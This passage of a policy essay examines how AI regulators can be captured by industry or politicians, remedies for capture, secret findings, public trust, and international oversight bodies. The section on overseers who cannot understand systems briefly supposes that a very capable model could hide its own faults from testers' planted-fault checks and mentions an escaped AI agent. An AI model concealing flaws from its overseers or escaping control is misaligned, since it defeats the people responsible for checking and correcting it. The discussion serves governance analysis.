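Public comment does not fully correct the imbalance. In a 2006 study of 40 federal rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that agencies tended to change their drafts in the direction business commenters wanted. Businesses also sent more comments than anyone else, so a legislature that relies on public comment to represent the public may mostly hear from companies.

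Possible warning signs at an AI overseer include findings that soften after the developer sees a draft, tests that the developer mostly runs, and rules that burden newcomers more than established companies. Any one of these may be innocent. For example, a developer may have corrected a real mistake in the draft, so the overseer should publish how many changes it makes at a developer's request and why.

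### Capture by politicians

A politician can capture an overseer by controlling its leaders' jobs, its budget or the release of its findings. Industry capture usually makes an overseer lenient towards all the established companies, while political capture tends to make it treat companies unequally, because the politician wants to reward some and punish others.

Maria Correia found in 2014 that companies with long-standing political connections, built through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Mihir Mehta and colleagues reported in 2020 that buyers fared better in merger reviews if they were based in the district or state of a member of Congress who sat on a committee overseeing the antitrust agencies. Both findings are correlations, and well-connected companies may differ in other ways, but the second is hard to explain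 without some political influence.

A legislator watching for political capture would look for similar companies that were treated differently, decisions that followed a public quarrel with the president, and test results that officials withheld without explanation. In 2026, two CAISI directors left within months, and the agency stopped publishing assessments in June. These events are consistent with political capture, though ordinary disorganisation could explain some of them.

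The remedies for capture by industry and capture by politicians can conflict. Stronger presidential control lets voters respond to a regulator that has become too close to industry by voting out the president, but it also gives the president a way to punish a company. Both kinds of capture can also occur together, if a company wins over a politician who then instructs the agency.

### Testing the remedies

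Requiring an overseer to publish its reasons is the least burdensome safeguard. If Commerce had been required to explain its June letter, outsiders could have compared Fable 5 with the models Commerce left alone. Officials can still hide their real motives, but they have to apply the reasons they publish to the next company or explain the difference.

Fixed terms help if they are long and cannot be renewed. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term, so he or she does not have to please anyone to be reappointed. Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article presents as a way for trustees to review one another often. These terms also give each trustee a reason not to annoy the others. A fixed term now does little to stop the president from dismissing officials at a federal agency that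 can give orders. Where fixed terms do protect officials, voters who elect a new government may still have the old one's regulators for years.

A cooling-off period stops staff from taking a job with a company they have recently supervised. Federal law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they examined. Such a rule would address the problem with the patent examiners, but it would discourage the AI specialists an overseer needs from joining, particularly if it hires them for only a few years. The overseer could pay them while they wait. At the salary IFP assumes, paying ten departing testers for a year would cost about $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's 2026 budget.

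A public advocate argues the public's side before a regulator. Many American states pay one to oppose electric companies' requests for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such advocates allowed the companies lower profits. An AI advocate could have her own technical staff and security clearance, and could challenge an approval inside the agency when no member of the public could do so in court. She would also lengthen each review, so a law that gave testers 30 days might give her only a week to object. Companies could try to capture her too, though she would have less to offer them than the regulator.

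Citizens' panels bring together ordinary people, often chosen by lot, to hear evidence and make recommendations. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites recent American examples in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah, and argues that such methods improve policy and rebuild trust. Rose works at IBM and previously ran public consultations at Meta. He also cites Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, who credits new ways of involving citizens with helping to raise trust there from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the Covid pandemic well, so it is uncertain how much the panels contributed.

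A company would find it hard to cultivate panel members who are chosen by lot and serve for a few weekends. However, a panel that only gives advice does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because the overseer can ignore it. The European Union has a procedure that falls between advice and a veto. If enough national parliaments object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review it, and may then keep, change or withdraw it. An AI law could similarly let a panel review the overseer's past year and require the overseer to answer each criticism in writing, with a copy to the legislature. Panels are better suited to judging priorities, such as how much delay a safety test is worth, than the quality of the test itself.

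Appeals correct mistakes in individual cases, but developers can also use them to wear down a small agency. If the law has an expiry date, developers can lobby for weaker rules whenever it comes up for renewal. One solution is to let only the overseer's power to stop models expire, while the reporting duties continue. Developers would then gain less by blocking renewal, and the government would still receive the information it needs to decide whether to restore that power.

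### Findings too dangerous to publish

A report explaining how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that an AI overseer might effectively become part of the intelligence services without the usual legal protections or, at the other extreme, avoid dangerous subjects so thoroughly that the United States learned about a model's abilities from an enemy.

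One way to hold an overseer to account when its findings are secret is to show them to a few legislators whose staff have security clearances. Congress has supervised the intelligence agencies this way since the 1970s. Members can ask for documents and cut budgets, but they may be unable to tell voters what they know. Senator Ron Wyden knew in March 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. He asked the director of national intelligence about it at a public hearing, got a false answer, and could not publicly correct it. The public learned of the programme from a leak three months later, and Congress ended it in 2015.

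Courts can also hear secret evidence in private. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected spies usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court had approved all four applications without hearing from anyone on the other side, though since 2015 it has been able to appoint outsiders with security clearances in important cases.

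A dispute over a model should go better, because the developer knows its own product and can challenge the tests. This is harder when the evidence includes intelligence, such as a report that foreign spies are using the model. When the US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025, it relied only on the public record, not on the government's classified evidence. British courts sometimes appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to represent a party who isn't allowed to see secret evidence, but once she has seen it, she generally cannot discuss it with that party. She may therefore miss a simple explanation that the developer's engineers could have given her.

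An overseer could publish the type of danger it tested for and whether the model passed, without revealing any test questions. It could publish the technical details after a fixed period, such as two years, unless a committee with security clearance agreed that they were still dangerous. It could often publish flaws sooner if they were specific to a model that nobody still used.

Secrecy also affects what an overseer chooses to study. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public would probably not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and left out jobs, privacy and inequality. The public could read most findings on those last three subjects, so it would have more evidence for judging the overseer's work.

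### Whom the public would trust

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. They weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, education, income and ethnicity. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable AI systems, 48% gave the highest score of 10 and 78% gave at least 6.

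The respondents agreed much less about who should provide the oversight. They chose one answer from a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, no oversight, and "none of the above", which was the most popular. More than half of those who chose another answer picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% also rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

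Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as no opinion, but some people who chose it may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Respondents were choosing whom they would trust to "manage and operate" advanced AI, which is different from regulating it. Someone might want a public-private partnership to run a powerful model and a government agency to inspect it.

Navigator Research's October poll, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI and let them choose up to three answers. Independent experts outside government and industry were chosen by 48%, a new federal agency like the FDA by 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21% each, while 17% trusted none of the choices. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*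 (2026) found that only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Americans seem to want an overseer that neither industry nor politicians control. But someone has to appoint and pay the independent experts, and the pollsters did not ask who that should be.

### When overseers cannot understand the systems

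Legislators, judges and reporters can check an overseer only if somebody can explain what the overseer found. Rost argues that advanced AI could leave nobody able to do this. He mainly considers a hypothetical superintelligent system with a role in government, but he says the same problem arises whenever a system's abilities grow faster than its overseers' tools for understanding it.

In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governors and eventually replace them. Rost argues that all of these checks depend on the overseer's ability to judge performance for itself. Without that ability, the overseer cannot follow the system's reasons, recognise a bad answer, or tell when to impose a penalty, so all the checks fail at once.

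Suppose an agency, a cleared committee and a court each review a model, and each misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on one test report that nobody can properly check, the figure could be as high as 20%, which is no better than having a single reviewer.

Rost distinguishes between a system that people cannot yet see into, but might with better tools, and one whose reasoning would be too complex for people to follow even if they could see all of it. Only the second would be a permanent obstacle. He concedes that much of his pessimism would no longer apply if the problem turns out to be only that people cannot yet see into the system.

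The most promising reply is that overseers can use AI tools themselves. A tool could read millions of lines of a model's activity records and pick out the few hundred a person should examine. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If an AI tool reports that a model can break into a bank's network, the tool can demonstrate the attack on a copy of the network, and testers can see that it works without understanding every step. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly succeeded in overseeing stronger models, and he thinks several AI systems with different goals might check one another.

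These tools work less well for showing that a model is safe, because there is no attack to demonstrate. An overseer might also have to buy its best tool from a company it regulates, and tools trained in similar ways may miss the same flaws. The overseer could use models from several developers and test them by hiding known faults in the records. If a tool found 45 of 50 planted faults, the overseer would have a rough idea of its reliability. But people would have designed those faults, and a very capable model might hide its own faults in ways they had not imagined.

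If the overseer still cannot tell whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model would stay off the market under an approval rule like the FDA's, but it would go on sale under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

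## Oversight across borders

A national rule about the burden of proof binds only developers that the national overseer can reach. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. American law could therefore cover most frontier development. But a criminal could still attack an American hospital with a model from a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in the United States.

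Open weights cross borders even more easily. A German overseer could forbid German companies to use a dangerous open model, but it could not delete the file from every laptop. QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026) reports a February speech in which Sam Altman gave this kind of model as an "obvious example" of why countries need to coordinate. He expected people to have free access to extremely capable biology models.

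Military systems are out of reach for a different reason: nobody sells them to the public. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that serves only military or defence purposes. Under a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026, US officials must make sure that no company can disable an AI system American forces depend on, according to Just Security. The armed forces might keep running a faulty model after a civilian regulator had recalled it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that people should stay involved in major military decisions by AI, but neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

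### Market access, chips and shared tests

A country can make any developer, domestic or foreign, follow its rules before selling there. The AI Act does this, and Hassabis's compulsory tests would too. This power depends on the size of the country's market. A developer that earned 20% of its revenue in Europe would probably change a model to stay, but it might leave a country that supplied 0.2%. A foreign laboratory that publishes its weights for free and has no local office to fine has little to lose by ignoring the rules.

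Chip controls take effect before a model is trained, because a laboratory needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips has to wait or train a smaller model.

This obstacle may shrink with time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 100 in four years, few enough to smuggle. An overseer also can't use chip controls to determine whether a particular model is safe.

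Countries can save effort by recognising one another's tests. If five countries each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, the developer would wait 150 days. Testing at the same time would shorten the wait but require five teams of scarce specialists. Aviation regulators have long accepted much of each other's work. The 737 MAX damaged that trust. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the European regulator did its own review before letting it fly again. A country could similarly accept foreign results for most AI risks and run its own test for the one it fears most. This would also catch some mistakes, since a second laboratory can find problems that the first missed.

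Governments already work on common tests through a network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The members compare methods and run joint exercises, but the network cannot require a developer to provide a model, and no member has to accept another's findings. Cooperation between two members has gone further, as when CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3.

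### Altman's forum

Altman wants an international body with more influence over governments and companies. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), able to respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. In the *Financial Times* in July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse models' abilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Axios describes a body that would certify countries, companies and safety standards.

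Suppose Brazil adopted the forum's rules on protecting model weights from theft. The forum would certify Brazil, and Brazilian banks could buy the newest American models. If Brazil stopped enforcing the rules, it could lose its certificate and its banks could lose access to the models.

This would give Brazil a reason to comply only if it valued American models and trusted the United States to keep supplying them. The cut-off of foreign users in June weakened that trust. At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said many countries in an American supply-chain initiative wanted reassurance about access to frontier models. Some companies were turning to Chinese models instead. The forum's rules would therefore have to bind the United States as well, perhaps by requiring a written finding and a chance to reply before a certified country could lose access.

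OpenAI has also been inconsistent about who could join. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane said in May China might take part. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he spoke of a forum for "different democratic countries" after AI executives met the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in June. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulators, but its standards are not legally binding.

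By September OpenAI's plan was closer to Carney's comparison than to the IAEA. The company proposed that CAISI, other national institutes and industry bodies develop common standards, including for AI that helps build its successors. The standards would cover how much of a company's research is automated, which automated work needs immediate human review, and how to grade incidents by severity. They would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*), and each government would decide whether to make them law.

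Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that common standards should let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Countries can compare evidence under voluntary standards, but verifying compliance requires someone with a right to inspect the company. The September plan leaves each government to decide whether to give anyone that right.

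### What nuclear inspectors can count

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can check nuclear material in most countries, within limits. Countries that joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras to check that none of it has gone missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it knows roughly how large a loss matters. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice in countries that accept it.

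The IAEA has no right to inspect the nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia, China or any other nuclear power, and it cannot enter a building by force. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009 and kept its weapons.

An AI inspector would have a harder job, partly because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors could count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use and ask for records of large training runs. But the same chips can run a video service or train a model that designs viruses, and an inspector would need access to the software to tell which. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they think safety could be a shared interest.

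Applying the nuclear bargain to AI would also exempt the wrong countries. The bargain lets the recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while inspectors concentrate on everyone else. An AI agency with the same exemption would not inspect the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power counted by the UN panel.

### The four models of 2023

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four kinds of institution, each with its own precedents, rather than a single agency for every task.

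| Institution | Job | Precedents | Closest thing built so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency | The institute network, without power to check compliance |
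| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines | Training promised by China |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together with computing power and models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Joint tests by national institutes, but no shared laboratory |

Governments have made the most progress on the commission. The UN panel has 40 members from every region and published its first report in July. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Ho and colleagues had warned that a commission would have little research to draw on and that its evidence could be politicised. The UN invited all 193 members to discuss the report in Geneva, but has so far authorised only one more such meeting, in May 2027.

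China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders and notes that WAICO sits outside the UN system. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

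Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, lists WAICO's aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. Participants in the July meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models, which does not require a treaty.

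### Trusteeship between states

None of these bodies is a trustee, but international law has three versions of trusteeship, each of which would put a different party in charge of AI.

The UN Trusteeship Council supervised 11 territories, all former colonies of countries defeated in the world wars. One country governed each territory for the benefit of its inhabitants. The council read that country's reports, accepted petitions from the inhabitants and sent missions to visit the territories. It suspended its work in 1994, after the last territory, Palau, became independent. In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested reviving it as a forum to act for future generations and, among other tasks, advise on global risks. Its work could then have included AI, but governments did not adopt the proposal.

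The UN Trusteeship Council's procedures would suit AI better than its legal basis would. The United States could report each year on the frontier models developed there, and a foreign hospital harmed by one could send a petition. But the council's authority came from agreements in which countries accepted supervision of how they governed land that was not theirs. The United States already has authority over its own companies and would have to volunteer for supervision.

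Under a 1982 treaty, the minerals of the deep seabed beneath international waters are the "common heritage of mankind", and no country may claim them. The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica manages them. Under the treaty's original system, a company that wants to explore offers two areas of equal estimated value, and the Authority reserves one for developing countries or its own use.

This works, as far as it does, because nobody owned the seabed beforehand. Anthropic's models belong to a company with shareholders, and its data centres are on some country's territory. A treaty that declared those models common heritage would take property from its owners, whereas the Authority only decides who may use something unowned. The idea would suit a model that many governments built together, because they could agree on its ownership from the start. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental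 AI cooperation organization* (2026) uses language close to that of common heritage, presenting WAICO as a step towards making AI "an international public good", but China has not offered to give up ownership of its companies' models.

The seabed treaty has trouble with powerful outsiders, even though the seabed it covers had no existing owners. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

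Ho and colleagues mention a more radical precedent, the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946. It would have owned or controlled the world's most dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. An international trustee for frontier models would face the same dispute over who must hand over their models first.

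In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti proposes a form of trusteeship that leaves ownership unchanged. He argues that because states control parts of a shared world and make decisions that harm people who cannot vote there, they owe foreigners some consideration. A government may still put its citizens first, but it should weigh the effects abroad, let those affected be heard, and avoid harming them when it can do so without loss to itself.

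Benvenisti's approach fits AI best because it starts from the fact that models have owners and host states. Under it, the Commerce Department could still have restricted Fable 5 in June, but it would have had to consider the British testers who were using the model and explain its decision to them. The weakness is that no court could make the department do this. In a 2018 article, Benvenisti added that remedies based on hearing people and answering them work poorly when machines make decisions from raw data.

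### Who would join, and who could start

European objections to an American forum are partly about dependence. After the June cut-off, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably resist having an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They would be accepting tests from an organisation whose largest funders made the models. Public money and foreign board members would help, but the United States could still restrict the models.

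China has a more direct objection, which is that it would have to follow standards led by a country that is trying to limit its supply of chips. The United States tightened those limits just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States would use a failed safety test as another reason to restrict exports.

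Many poorer countries have priorities other than safety. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. A health ministry that cannot afford computing power gains little from a safety certificate for someone else's model. Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Poorer countries may accept safety rules more readily if they also get training, computing power and a vote.

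Negotiating all this among 193 countries could take many years. Supporters of a smaller club argue that a few governments could cover most frontier development now. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with American rules alone and trying to expand them later. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would shrink as its laboratories caught up. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

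An international agreement on AI could be useful with only two members. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November. In Shenzhen they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Neither step lets one country inspect the other's laboratories, but an incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

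A club can also grow. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, with 16 members. It now has about 40, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of places on its public lists of poor performers. An AI club could publish a similar list of countries that let developers ignore serious risks, and chip sellers and cloud companies could check customers there more carefully. Countries outside the club would complain that they had no part in writing the rules, as many have about the task force. The club could reduce that problem by training those countries' testers and publishing its membership conditions before it listed any country.
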